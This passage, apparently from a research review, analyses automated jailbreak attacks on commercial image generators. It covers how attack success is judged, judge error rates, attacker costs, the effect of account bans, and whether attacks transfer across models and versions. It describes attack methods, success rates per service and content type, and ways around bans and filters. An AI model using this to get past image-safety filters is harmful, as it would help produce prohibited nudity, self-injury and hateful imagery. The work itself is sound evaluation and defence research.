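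Attackers can also share a strategy, which, unlike a finished prompt, works for many scenes. A strategy is a short text that other language models can follow, although Kharlapenko and colleagues found that it doesn't always work as well with a different model. They are withholding the strategies and prompts they found but plan to release the code, so another team would have to repeat the discovery stage.

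## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Reported success rates for automated attacks range from 13% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers define success. For example, Liu and colleagues reported a 73% success rate for TCBS-Attack on DALL·E 3, using one automatic judge and four images per prompt. With a second judge, the rate for the same attack was 60%, or 37% with only one image per prompt. DALL·E 3 returned an image for 93% of the prompts.

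An attack's success rate depends on which rule the image has to break, who judges it, how many images the generator makes for each prompt, and whether the rate counts prompts or images.

### What the attack has to achieve

The weakest definition of success counts every prompt that gets past the filters, whatever the picture shows. *MacPrompt* (2026), which presents an attack that mixes languages within a prompt, calls this the bypass rate and reports it separately from ASR-N. The 72% that Huang and colleagues reported for PGJ on DALL·E 3 is a bypass rate, so it does not mean that 72% of the prompts produced forbidden pictures.

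An attack can bypass filters much more often than it succeeds, because rewriting a request until it passes a filter often makes the image harmless too. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, a 2025 benchmark, Jin, Weng and colleagues set five conditions for a jailbreak: the prompt has to pass the prompt filter, the model has to draw something prohibited, the image has to pass the output filter, a judge has to consider it harmful, and it has to match the original request. They tested PGJ with 400 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using GPT-4o-mini as the prompt filter and an image classifier as the output filter. About 52% of the prompts got past both filters, but only 5.75% produced an image that GPT-4o judged harmful. Across seven models, PGJ's bypass rate stayed near 50% and its success rate never rose above 6%.

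Even the lower figure overstates the attack's success, because it leaves out the fifth condition, that the image must match the original request. Jin and colleagues score this condition separately, and only 37% of PGJ's images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 met it.

The prompts also have to ask for something forbidden. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel 8,797 supposedly harmful prompts from earlier collections, 36.8% were judged safe or irrelevant. The share was almost the same in I2P, which several of the teams discussed above took their prompts from. Prompt collections for text models have the same problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined ten "harmful" prompts about politics from a well-known comparison of jailbreaks and found that only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited.

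### Counting tries

With the formula from the first section, a 30% chance per image becomes a 76% chance over four independent images:

1 − (1 − 0.3)^4 = 1 − 0.24 = 0.76.

As the results for material substitution showed, real prompts usually gain less from extra tries, because some work much more often than others. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Ring-A-Bell succeeded for 29.8% of nudity prompts with one image and 50.5% with four, well short of 76%. A simple mixture gives nearly the same result. If half the prompts work 60% of the time and the other half never work, the average for one image is 30%, and the share of prompts that succeed within four is

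0.5 × (1 − 0.4^4) = 0.49.

In the extreme case, 30% of the prompts always work and the rest never do, so extra tries do not raise the success rate. Calculating a four-image rate from a one-image rate therefore requires knowing how much the prompts differ in their chance of success.

Testing only one image per prompt can miss a successful attack, because each image starts from different random noise and the same prompt can produce a harmless image and then a forbidden one. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) studied models whose developers had tried to erase a concept. They took prompts that produced nothing forbidden from one fixed noise pattern and changed only the noise. The concept came back in up to 55% of the new images, depending on the erasure method.

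However, many tries can make an attack look better than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2, a text model, 50 times each, using a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88% with about as many tries. The two tests used different judges, but the gap is small enough to suggest that the jailbreak added little. A fair test of an attack on an image generator would give the plain request as many tries as the reworded one.

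Researchers also mix up rates per prompt and rates per image. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured RISE's success per prompt and generated three images for each, so their best result on DALL·E 3, 13.3%, could correspond to between 4.4% and 13.3% of images.

### How often judges are wrong

Kharlapenko and colleagues labelled about 1,300 images from several services to find out how far automatic judges can be trusted. Members of the research team marked each image as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and only explicit violations counted as successes.

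The labellers often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For nudity it was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the service. It was lower on a set of 433 DALL·E 3 images in other categories, ranging from 0.24 for hateful images to 0.38 for self-injury. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore compared attack methods only on female nudity, which the services also prohibit consistently.

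Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Recall is the share of real violations that the judge catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts that many earlier papers used, had a recall of 8% and a precision of 67% for nudity on DALL·E 3. The set contained 189 images, and people had marked 53 as explicit violations. With those totals, the published percentages can be turned back into counts:

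| Judge | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Correctly passed | Share of images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 4 | 49 | 2 | 134 | 3% |
| InternVL2, an open-weight vision-language model | 42 | 11 | 79 | 57 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written criteria | 37 | 16 | 18 | 118 | 29% |
| Human labels | 53 | – | – | 136 | 28% |

NudeNet classified 138 of the 189 images correctly (73%), barely more than the 72% that a judge would get by never flagging anything. InternVL2 caught most of the violations but also flagged more than half of the acceptable images. Gemini's total is close to the human total partly because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. A third of the images it flagged were not explicit violations.

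NudeNet did much better on Leonardo.ai, a more permissive service, where it caught 55% of the violations. On the four stricter systems it caught between 5% and 24%. (The paper's text gives 4–8%, which doesn't match its table.) The stricter services have probably already removed the images that a simple detector can recognise, leaving the ones it tends to miss.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what such errors do to a success rate. If the true rate is *α*, the judge's recall is *r* and its false-alarm rate is *f*, the measured rate will on average be

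*rα* + *f*(1 − *α*).

If 10% of attacks truly succeeded, the error rates in the table imply that NudeNet would report a success rate of about 2%, Gemini 19% and InternVL2 60%. Ordinary testing would probably produce fewer false alarms, because Kharlapenko and colleagues deliberately included many images that Gemini had scored highly. Even so, the choice of judge can clearly affect the reported success rate more than the choice of attack.

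Gemini's error rates also depend on the cutoff. It scores each image from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.7 or more. On a slightly different set of DALL·E 3 images, raising the cutoff to 0.8 removed every false alarm but reduced recall from 77% to 9%.

Other studies also find large differences between judges but differ on which is best. Jin and colleagues compared image checkers with human labels on about 11,400 generated images. GPT-4o caught 86% of the harmful images and wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 4% of the harmful images, and its scores ranked harmful images above harmless ones no better than chance. This is odd enough for a commercial product that the test setup may have been faulty. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), a moderation API did best of three checkers, agreeing with people on 89.2% of 400 images.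 The other two, both common in research on image generators, agreed on 73.5% and 59.0%. Overall agreement and recall (the share of harmful images caught) measure different things, and the two image sets differed, so a judge that works well in one study still needs checking in the next.

Classifiers can miss even obvious nudity. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a nudity detector on pictures chosen because the nudity was easy to see, and the detector recognised only 68% to 73% of them. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye and colleagues scored the images from one set of generated prompts with three classifiers. The average success rate was 51% with NudeNet, 12% with Q16, which covers a wider range of harms, and 1.5% with Stable Diffusion's own filter.

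A model that judges images well may still be a poor prompt filter. In Jin and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o caught 91% of harmful prompts but also flagged 55% of harmless ones. The smaller GPT-4o-mini caught 84% of the harmful prompts and flagged 14% of the harmless ones. A list of forbidden words caught only 16% of the harmful prompts and flagged fewer than 2% of the harmless ones.

Using the same judge for every system does not guarantee a fair comparison, because a judge can make different mistakes on different systems. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automatic judges to the same answers from two text models. According to human labels, attacks succeeded at similar rates on the two models, 4.2% and 5.0%. One judge rated the first model more vulnerable, by 4.4% to 1.9%, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. Another rated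 the second more vulnerable, by 7.7% to 3.5%, a statistically significant difference. The human labels came from a single person, so they are only a rough reference. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming text models and found that 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition.

### Running earlier attacks again

Kharlapenko and colleagues then reran several published attacks. On local versions of Stable Diffusion, SneakyPrompt reached 100%, PGJ 96% and MacPrompt 92%, all within four points of the published results. All three scored 0% on DALL·E 3.

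The paper presents this mainly as a problem with judges, but lenient judging cannot explain why these three results are lower than the local ones, because the methods' own judges also found no successes on DALL·E 3. DALL·E 3's safeguards are the likelier cause. The contrast with Huang and colleagues' 72% for PGJ on the same service is harder to interpret, because their figure was a bypass rate for five kinds of content and dates from 2024. OpenAI may have changed the service since then, and the later test used different prompts and a different language model to rewrite them.

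The evidence against weak judges is stronger for attacks that train a model to write prompts. Such a model learns to write whatever its judge rewards, including prompts the judge wrongly counts as successful. In the researchers' own version of FGPI, the local judge counted 55 of 75 prompts as successful, while Gemini, with the stricter criteria, counted five. Curiosity-driven red-teaming scored 100% with the judge that had guided its training and 0% with Gemini.

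RPG-RT, for which Cao and colleagues had reported 31% on DALL·E 3, shows how judge errors and repeated tries combine. In the rerun, NudeNet found at least one success for 17 of 33 prompts (52%), while Gemini found three violations in 990 images (0.3%). The paper reports these percentages side by side, but the first counts prompts and the second counts images. Gemini's three images can come from at most three prompts, so the success rate per prompt still falls sharply, from 52% to at most 9%.

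False alarms could account for much of it. In the table above, NudeNet wrongly flagged two of 136 acceptable images, or about 1.5%. RPG-RT made 30 images per prompt. If the errors were independent and the attack never worked, roughly 36% of prompts would still have at least one false success (1 − (1 − 0.015)^30). Training the attack against NudeNet could push the figure higher. An attack can therefore look successful even when the judge misses almost every real violation.

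When the researchers trained RPG-RT with Gemini as the judge, 1.7% of its images on DALL·E 3 counted as violations. They also tested about 2,000 of the prompts that Li and colleagues had released for DREAM, without repeating DREAM's training. Gemini scored 0.8% of these as successful on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2, a newer OpenAI model.

There are good reasons not to treat these results as final. The researchers work for White Circle, an AI safety company, and their paper compares their own method with rival methods. They also labelled the images themselves, with little written guidance. An outside team might label the same images differently, particularly borderline cases.

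The reruns differ in how closely they reproduced the original attacks. The researchers had the original code for SneakyPrompt and RPG-RT, but they rebuilt MacPrompt and FGPI from the published descriptions and used a different language model for PGJ. Cao and colleagues had not released the ten prompts they used on DALL·E 3, so the rerun used 33 others. A failed reconstruction is weaker evidence than a failed run of the original program, although the close match on local models suggests that the versions of PGJ and MacPrompt were sound. A score of 0% also has a margin of error. If the SneakyPrompt test used all of its roughly 200 prompts, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%.

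RISE's own figures may be too low. The researchers appear to have reviewed only images that Gemini had flagged, which would remove false alarms but not find violations that Gemini missed. Gemini's recall of 70% on DALL·E 3 is probably too high, because the labelled set contained extra images with high Gemini scores. Jin and colleagues' human check seems to have the same limitation as RISE's. Their human-verified rates are never higher than GPT-4o's, as would happen if people looked only at the images GPT-4o had flagged.

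### Why two studies from 2026 disagree

Mustafa and colleagues reported that one plain-language strategy succeeded 69% to 74% of the time on four commercial systems. Kharlapenko and colleagues used an automated search with thousands of calls and reached success rates of 13.3% on DALL·E 3, 9.5% on Google's Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% on GPT-Image-2. The studies almost certainly measured different things, since it would be surprising if a few hand-written prompts worked so much better than a search that keeps only its best strategies.

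These differences are documented in the two papers:

| | Mustafa and colleagues | Kharlapenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Restricted or unsafe images of several kinds | Female nudity for the main results |
| Standard for success | No written criteria for the commercial tests | Explicit violations only; borderline images count as failures |
| Judge | Existing safety checkers and "qualitative inspection" | Gemini, then human review |
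| Systems | Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen | DALL·E 3, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2 |
| Images per attempt | Not stated | Three per prompt |
| Prompts | Written by the researchers to fit each strategy | Written by a language model during the search |

RISE's own results vary clearly by type of content. For self-injury on Nano Banana 2, the estimated success rate was 47%, five times the rate for nudity. For hateful images, it was between 21% and 33% on the three services. The researchers calculated most of these figures by multiplying Gemini's success rate by its precision on a labelled sample, so they are less certain than the nudity results. Still, treating 13% as RISE's limit on commercial systems ignores most of the forbidden categories, as well as Leonardo.ai, where the human-confirmed rate for nudity was 40%.

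The choice of systems probably explains less. Both studies tested a Google product, and material substitution scored 71% on Gemini while RISE scored 9.5% for nudity on Nano Banana 2. This is the closest comparison available, but it is not an exact match because Mustafa and colleagues don't say which image model Gemini was using.

The standard for success is probably the main cause of the gap. Mustafa and colleagues' published example of material substitution describes a sculpture. Under Kharlapenko and colleagues' rules, many such pictures would probably count as borderline at most, and therefore as failures. This is an inference from one example, since neither team has scored the other's images. By the formula above, a judge with many false alarms could also produce a gap of this size without any difference in the attacks, but nobody has measured the error rate of the judging in Mustafa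 and colleagues' commercial tests.

Other explanations are more speculative. Mustafa and colleagues may have allowed several images per attempt or left out prompts that failed in early trials. The companies may also have tightened their filters between the two studies, which appeared in April and September.

Mustafa and colleagues could settle much of this inexpensively by rescoring their existing nudity images against the nudity criteria that Kharlapenko and colleagues plan to publish. They would not need to send any new requests to a service.

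## Working out the cost of an unsafe image

An attack that works 3% of the time sounds weak, but at a few cents a try it can still be a cheap way to get a forbidden image. The total cost of *n* successes is roughly

*C*(*n*) = *D* + *nkc* + *L* + *H* + *A*,

where *D* is the cost of discovering the attack, *k* is the average number of target calls per success, and *c* is the price of a call. *L*, *H* and *A* are the costs of labour, hardware and lost accounts.

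An attacker incurs some of these costs only once, however many images they want. The main one is discovery, and another is the labour of setting up the software. The other costs grow with each success. If *F* is the fixed cost and *v* is the marginal cost of one more success, the average cost per success over *n* successes is *F*/*n* + *v*. *F* usually matters most when the attacker wants one image, but hardly matters when they want thousands.

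### How many calls RISE needs

RISE, the automated search for strategies, is a useful test case because Kharlapenko and colleagues published its budgets. On each of three commercial services, it had 2,500 calls to discover strategies for producing female nudity and 1,500 to exploit the best five. It makes three calls per prompt, so the number of calls per successful prompt is three divided by the success rate. In the exploitation stage, people confirmed successes for 13.33% of prompts on DALL·E 3, 9.47% on Nano Banana 2 and 3.27% on GPT-Image-2, or about 23, 32 and 92 calls per successful prompt. The number of calls per image may be a little lower, because some prompts produce more than one forbidden image.

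The discovery stage also produced successes, at rates of 5.16%, 5.72% and 1.52%. If every prompt used all three of its calls, that is about 43, 48 and 13 successful prompts. Across both stages, RISE needed about 36 calls per success on DALL·E 3, 42 on Nano Banana 2 and 138 on GPT-Image-2.

The GPT-Image-2 figure is the least certain. A budget of 1,500 calls covers at most 500 prompts, so a 3.27% rate means no more than about 16 successes. The 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 5%, or roughly 150 to 58 calls per success. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because all the prompts came from five strategies.

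The type of content can matter more than the choice of service. At the success rates Kharlapenko and colleagues estimated for images of self-injury, RISE would take only about six calls per success on Nano Banana 2. On DALL·E 3 it would take about 330, even with a different language model writing the prompts.

### From calls to money

Nano Banana 2 cost $0.067 per image at standard resolution in August 2026, according to Google. GPT-Image-2 is harder to price because OpenAI charges by the token and better images use more tokens. *GPT Image 2 low vs medium vs high* (Joe, 2026) lists OpenAI's April estimates for a square image as $0.006 at low quality, $0.053 at medium and $0.211 at high. OpenAI removed DALL·E 3 from its API on 12 May 2026, as Notebookcheck reports. LangDB's *dall-e-3 by openai* lists its former price as $0.04 for a standard square image.

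| Service and quality | Price per image | Calls per success | Call cost per success | Call cost of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, standard | $0.040 | 23 | $0.90 | $100 |
| Nano Banana 2, standard | $0.067 | 32 | $2.12 | $168 |
| GPT-Image-2, low | $0.006 | 92 | $0.55 | $15 |
| GPT-Image-2, medium | $0.053 | 92 | $4.86 | $133 |
| GPT-Image-2, high | $0.211 | 92 | $19.36 | $528 |

GPT-Image-2 needs four times as many calls per success as DALL·E 3, but at low quality each success would cost less. The success rates were published without a quality setting, so the table assumes the same rate at all three settings. That may be wrong, since a rougher image could be less explicit or harder for a filter to recognise.

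The table also prices every call as a finished image. A prompt that the service refuses before generating anything uses no image tokens, so it may cost almost nothing. If 80% of calls were refused this way and were free, a success on GPT-Image-2 at medium quality would cost about $0.97 in calls instead of $4.86.

Both companies also halve their prices for batch jobs, which return results later. The discount suits the exploitation stage, where the strategies are already fixed. It is less useful for discovery, because each round of the search depends on the results of the previous one.

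In November 2026, OpenAI charged $30 per million image tokens for its newer image models, versions 2.5 and 2.6, the same rate as for GPT-Image-2 at its launch. But the number of tokens per image differs between models, and Kharlapenko and colleagues' success rates don't cover the newer ones.

### Hardware, judging and labour

The cost of renting graphics cards for RISE's prompt writer depends on how long the search runs. Kharlapenko and colleagues report the number of calls instead of the running time, because running time varies with how fast the service responds and how many requests it allows.

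RISE sends up to 15 requests at once, and according to OpenAI's guide, complex prompts can take up to two minutes. If every request took that long, RISE would make 7.5 calls a minute and finish all 4,000 in roughly nine hours. Assuming an H200 card rents for $4 an hour, the researchers' four cards would cost about $142. A single card, which is probably enough, would cost about $36.

RISE also uses a vision-language model to score the images, which adds to the cost. If each judgement uses 2,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, scoring 4,000 images would cost about $15 at Google's August price for Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer relative of the judge that RISE used. That is small compared with the cost of generating 4,000 images at most prices, but not compared with the $24 that low-quality images would cost.

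Labour is probably the largest fixed cost for a small operation. The estimates below assume a technically skilled person spends ten hours, at $40 an hour, installing and configuring the software. Developing RISE took far more work. Kharlapenko and colleagues had to calibrate the judge, and they mention failed pilot runs not included in the published budgets. A later user with their code and criteria would avoid most of this work.

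### When automation becomes cheaper

Suppose someone working by hand needs ten tries per success, at three minutes a try, and values their time at $20 an hour. Ten tries roughly matches the ratio in *Adversarial Nibbler*, while the three minutes and the wage are guesses. Each success then costs $10 in labour plus the price of ten images. The person has no fixed costs, so automation becomes cheaper once the number of successes exceeds

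*n** = *F* / (*v*_hand − *v*_auto).

If *v*_auto is higher than *v*_hand, automation never becomes cheaper. The table shows this formula applied to RISE with one rented card. The last column is for a harder case, in which the person needs 40 tries and two hours per success.

| Service and quality | RISE: fixed cost | RISE: marginal cost | Break-even, 30 minutes by hand | Break-even, 2 hours by hand |
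|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, standard | $532 | $1.18 | 58 | 13 |
| Nano Banana 2, standard | $599 | $2.52 | 74 | 15 |
| GPT-Image-2, low | $447 | $1.71 | 54 | 12 |
| GPT-Image-2, medium | $564 | $6.02 | 125 | 16 |
| GPT-Image-2, high | $959 | $20.52 | Never | 34 |

These figures leave out the successes that RISE finds during discovery. Counting them would lower the break-even point for GPT-Image-2 at medium quality from 125 to about 108.

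Half an hour may underestimate the time a person needs, because *Adversarial Nibbler* used a looser standard for success than Kharlapenko and colleagues did. If a person's prompts worked as often as those from RISE's best strategies, they would need about 31 prompts per success on GPT-Image-2, with three images each. At three minutes a prompt, that is about an hour and a half, and the break-even point at medium quality falls to about 19. Nobody has measured how often people succeed by hand under the stricter standard, so it is unclear which estimate is closer.

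The other assumption that matters is setup time, which accounts for $400 of the $564 fixed cost at medium quality. If someone packaged the software so that it took one hour to install instead of ten, the 30-minute break-even point would fall from 125 to about 45.

A hobbyist may not count their time as a cost. Then only the bills matter, and generating ten images by hand costs $0.53 at medium quality, compared with RISE's marginal cost of $6.02. A monthly subscription can be cheaper still: CostBench, a price-comparison site, lists ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month for about 50 images a day, or just over a cent per image for someone who uses the whole allowance.

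Such an allowance also limits volume. At 50 images a day, RISE's 4,000 calls would take 80 days. The API's limits are much higher, at 20, 150 or 250 images a minute depending on the customer's tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2* page. OpenAI raises the tier automatically as the customer spends more. Even the lowest limit is well above RISE's estimated 7.5 calls a minute, so these limits would barely slow it down.

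### What bans add

Bans could cost an attacker much more than rate limits. If the service closes an account after *R* refusals, a share *f* of calls ends in refusal, and a replacement account costs *a*, then *N* calls add

*A* = *afN*/*R*.

The table uses a hypothetical refusal rate of 80% and a price of $10 per replacement account. For simplicity, eight of the ten manual tries are also refused. The other assumptions are the same as in the 30-minute case.

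| Refusals before a ban | Accounts RISE loses during discovery | Break-even, GPT-Image-2 (medium) | Break-even, Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 125 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 152 | 78 |
| 100 | 20 | Never | 125 |
| 10 | 200 | Never | Never |

Bans raise the cost of RISE more because it collects far more refusals per success. If a ban follows ten refusals, the cost of a success on GPT-Image-2 rises from about $11 to $19 by hand and from $6 to $79 with RISE. Under these assumptions, automation never becomes cheaper than working by hand if the limit is below about 145 refusals on GPT-Image-2 or about 21 on Nano Banana 2.

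For an attacker with only one account, a ban ends the attempt. Even with RISE's strategies already prepared, a limit of ten refusals would allow about four prompts on GPT-Image-2, giving a 13% chance of at least one success. A limit of 100 would raise that chance to about 75%.

To help identify repeat offenders, OpenAI's guide recommends that apps attach a stable, anonymised identifier for each user to every image request. OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E-3?* explains that this helps the company "monitor and detect abuse". The identifier would presumably let OpenAI distinguish one abusive customer from everyone else using the same app. But it is optional, and an attacker with their own API account can leave it out.

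Replacing an account may also take more than a new email address. GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 have no free API tier, so the attacker needs a way to pay. When OpenAI released an earlier model, gpt-image-1, it warned that some developers might have to verify their organisation before using it. Checks like this raise *a*, which has the same effect on the formula as lowering *R*. A limit of 1,000 refusals at $100 per account would cost the attacker as much as a limit of 100 at $10 per account.

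Some features of the API help attackers. When OpenAI's filters block a request, the error can specify whether the problem was the input or the generated image and give a broad category such as violence, though it doesn't reveal the filter's scores. These details help honest developers fix their apps, but they also mean that an attacker doesn't have to guess the stage from the timing of the refusal, as Villa and colleagues did. API customers can also choose a less restrictive moderation setting, which Kharlapenko and colleagues describe as much more permissive than the default. Their figure of 3.27% is for the default setting.

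OpenAI's guide doesn't specify how many refusals lead to a ban, and attack studies rarely help establish the number. Kharlapenko and colleagues publish the number of calls for each service but not the number of refusals, warnings or suspended accounts. They evidently made thousands of calls, so either the services tolerated a lot of failures or the team used several accounts. The two explanations imply very different costs for an attacker. Researchers could distinguish between them by recording when each account received a warning or lost access, which would take little extra work.

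### Why different measures favour different attacks

Under the 30-minute assumption, working by hand on GPT-Image-2 succeeds once in ten calls and RISE once in 92. For 100 images at medium quality and with no bans, the average cost per image is $10.53 by hand and $11.66 with RISE. If the strategies keep working long enough to produce 1,000 images, RISE's average falls to $6.59, while the average by hand stays the same.

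Ranking by time gives yet another order. The person gets a first image in about half an hour. Someone starting with RISE spends ten hours on setup before making any calls, although the search might then find its first success long before discovery ends. Once the strategies are ready, RISE takes about 12 minutes per success and needs very little human attention.

An attacker may also need many more calls than the average. On GPT-Image-2, RISE needs an average of 92 calls per success, but a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 270 calls, which cost roughly $14 at medium quality, assuming every prompt has the same independent chance of working. An attacker with a deadline or a single account may care more about this number than about the average.

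Even for a single attack, the most efficient number of images per prompt can depend on what the researchers count. TCBS-Attack, the word-level search by Liu and colleagues, succeeded for 22.0% of prompts with one image and 52.5% with four. If only the final images are counted, one image per prompt looks more efficient, at 4.5 images per successful prompt compared with 7.6. But the attack also makes an average of 532 calls searching for each prompt. Including those, the total is about 2,400 calls per successful prompt with one image and 1,020 with four, so an attacker who has already run the search has good reason to generate more than one image.

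## Testing whether an attack carries over and survives updates

The cost estimates for RISE assume that its strategies keep working once the search has found them. On GPT-Image-2 at medium quality, an attacker would have to run it continuously for roughly 25 hours to reach the break-even point of 125 images. If OpenAI blocked the strategies sooner, the attacker would have done better to work by hand. A published attack may likewise fail when someone copies it for a different picture, a different service or a later version.

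### Four things that can change

Researchers use "transfer" for several kinds of reuse, and an attack can pass one test and fail another.

| What changes | What stays the same | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Strategy or trained prompt writer, service, version | Whether one discovery yields many different pictures |
| The image model | Prompts and, if possible, filters | Whether another model draws the same forbidden content |
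| The filter's strictness | Prompts or prompt writer, image model | Whether the attack depended on a lenient filter |
| The version | Prompts, service | Whether the attack survives updates |

An attack can be tested on new scenes only if it is a strategy or a trained prompt writer. Cao and colleagues' trained model did fairly well on such a test, losing only five percentage points on prompts it had not seen.

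To test whether an attack transfers, researchers should freeze it before they see any results from the new target, and change only one thing between the old target and the new one. Both targets should get the same number of calls and images per prompt, and the same judge should score the results. On a hosted service, a new version may change the model and the filters together, so outsiders usually can't tell which change stopped an attack.

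The test should also include plain requests as a control. On DALL·E 3, TCBS-Attack beat ready-made prompts by only four prompts out of 30, so its 73% success rate is weak evidence of transfer from Stable Diffusion.

Rerunning an attack unchanged on a new system tests whether someone who already has the attack can still use it. But an attacker can also search for a new one, so measuring how hard the new system is to break requires a fresh search on it, with the same number of calls as the original search.

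All of these tests need many prompts when success rates are low. Researchers would need about 1,500 prompts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 3% to 1.5%, assuming separate samples.

### Tightening only the filter

Kharlapenko and colleagues ran a controlled test of the third kind of transfer. They kept the image model, FLUX.2, fixed and changed only the threshold of the output filter, OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores sexual content from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.85, the filter blocks only images with very high scores, while at 0.05 it blocks almost anything suspicious.

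The researchers trained two kinds of attacker against the lenient filter: their version of FGPI and curiosity-driven red-teaming, which rewards a language model for trying unfamiliar prompts. The table shows the percentage of images that Gemini counted as violations.

| Attacker | Trained and tested on the lenient filter | Trained on lenient, tested on strict | Trained and tested on the strict filter |
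|---|---|---|---|
| FGPI version, rewarded by a weak judge | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| FGPI version, rewarded by Gemini | 8.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Curiosity-driven, rewarded by Gemini | 13.0 | 0 | 0 |

An untrained prompt writer scored 2.5% on the lenient filter, so training with Gemini as the judge had improved results there, but none of that improvement carried over to the strict filter. The attackers had probably learnt to produce images that scored just low enough to pass the lenient filter, and those scores would still be far too high for the strict one.

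Training directly against the strict filter failed for another reason: as described earlier, it produced too few violations to learn from.

The true success rates may be slightly above the reported zeros. For the FGPI version, each test used 75 prompts with five rewrites each, or 375 images if each rewrite produced one. Zero successes in 375 independent tries would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.8%, and that limit could be higher because rewrites of the same prompt are not independent. Even so, the fall from 8.3% is far too large to be due to chance.

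RISE, which searched against the strict filter from the start, got past it for nearly 5% of prompts. The experiment shows that an attack trained on a lenient system can be useless on a strict one, but that a better search can still succeed. It does not account for the harmless pictures a strict filter blocks. A threshold of 0.05 would probably block many of them, which a company with paying customers might not accept.

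Training gains on a local model can also fail to carry over to a commercial service. After training on RISE's results, the private prompt writer scored higher on FLUX.2, but on DALL·E 3 it scored 5.35%, compared with 6.19% for the untrained version. That gap is only about seven prompts, so training probably had little effect on the DALL·E 3 results.

### Old prompts on new services

Testing released prompts is simpler because it doesn't require rebuilding the program that generated them. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested 2,048 released prompts from DREAM, which had generated half of them against Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a text filter and half against the same model with an image filter.

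Gemini classified 0.8% of prompts as successful on DALL·E 3, or about 16 prompts if the figure covers both halves. Some may be false positives, since people did not confirm them. No prompts succeeded on GPT-Image-2, which suggests a true success rate below about 0.15%.

Li and colleagues' own raters had counted 16 of 50 prompts (32%) as successful on DALL·E 3. The two tests can't show how much of the fall from 32% to 0.8% came from patches or other changes to the service, because the judges and the selection of prompts also differed.

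The attack in *GenBreak* (2025) is harder to assess. Its training penalises gibberish and controls the use of symbols, which should help with transfer because readable prompts are more likely to survive filters and rewriting. The supplement to the later conference version (2026) includes example prompts and images from transfer attacks on commercial models. These can show that some prompts carry over, but calculating a success rate also requires counting the prompts that failed.

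The highest transfer rates come from *TYPO* (2026), an attack that aims for pictures filled with written instructions. *TYPO* optimised prompts on one commercial model and then tried them unchanged on others. Prompts made for GPT-Image-2 succeeded more than 70% of the time on every other model tested. Those made for Nano Banana Pro reached 81% on Qwen-Image-2, and those made for Qwen-Image-2 reached 83% on Seedream 5.0 Lite.

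These rates don't contradict the DREAM result, because the content is different. A filter that recognises nudity well may be poor at reading a page of text inside a picture. The search also seems to matter less than the basic format. In a separate test, the full method succeeded 95% of the time, and a version without repeated optimisation succeeded 62% of the time. Much of what carries over between models may therefore be a general weakness to this kind of picture, which an attacker could exploit without any search.

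### Are newer generators easier to break?

In October 2026, the Swiss news site Watson reported that researchers had bypassed OpenAI's and Google's blocks on nude images. According to Kern's (2026) summary in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, newer models are reportedly even more prone to producing such images.

In the published results for OpenAI's models, however, RISE succeeded much less often for nudity on GPT-Image-2 than on DALL·E 3, which is years older. The pattern is different for other kinds of content (see the table of success rates per prompt).

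| Content | DALL·E 3 (%) | Nano Banana 2 (%) | GPT-Image-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, discovery stage | 5.2 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| Nudity, exploitation stage | 13.3 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| Graphic violence | 5.4 | 20.9 | 19.1 |
| Self-injury | 0.9 | 47.0 | 11.2 |
| Hateful or dehumanising images | 32.9 | 21.3 | 31.0 |
| Suicide | 10.1 | 9.0 | 7.4 |

People confirmed the successes for nudity and for self-injury on DALL·E 3. The other figures are estimates adjusted for Gemini's precision. For hateful images on GPT-Image-2, the precision estimate of 60% is based on 30 flagged images that one person labelled. That sample alone leaves a range of about 22% to 39% for the success rate, which is too wide to establish a difference from DALL·E 3. The difference between the two models for suicide is also inconclusive.

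The difference for graphic violence is too large to explain this way. Allowing for the small labelled samples, the rate was about 4–7% on DALL·E 3 and 13–25% on GPT-Image-2. However, different models wrote the prompts for the two services. On DALL·E 3, the usual Qwen model found too few violations for violence and self-injury, so Kharlapenko and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4.1. Using Qwen on both services would probably have made DALL·E 3 look even harder to attack. Nobody has tried GPT-4.1 on GPT-Image-2 in the same way, so the exact gap is unknown.

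One possible explanation is that a more capable image model follows indirect descriptions better. An older model may draw a harmless substitute literally or leave out many of the details, while a newer one may infer the intended scene. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 reports much better instruction following and world knowledge. But RISE's results don't test this explanation, because the two services also have different filters and may have different rules about violence.

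One could test this directly by giving the same indirect descriptions to an older and a newer open-weight model, with all filters turned off, and asking people which pictures showed the forbidden content. If the newer model produced such pictures more often, the explanation would have some support.

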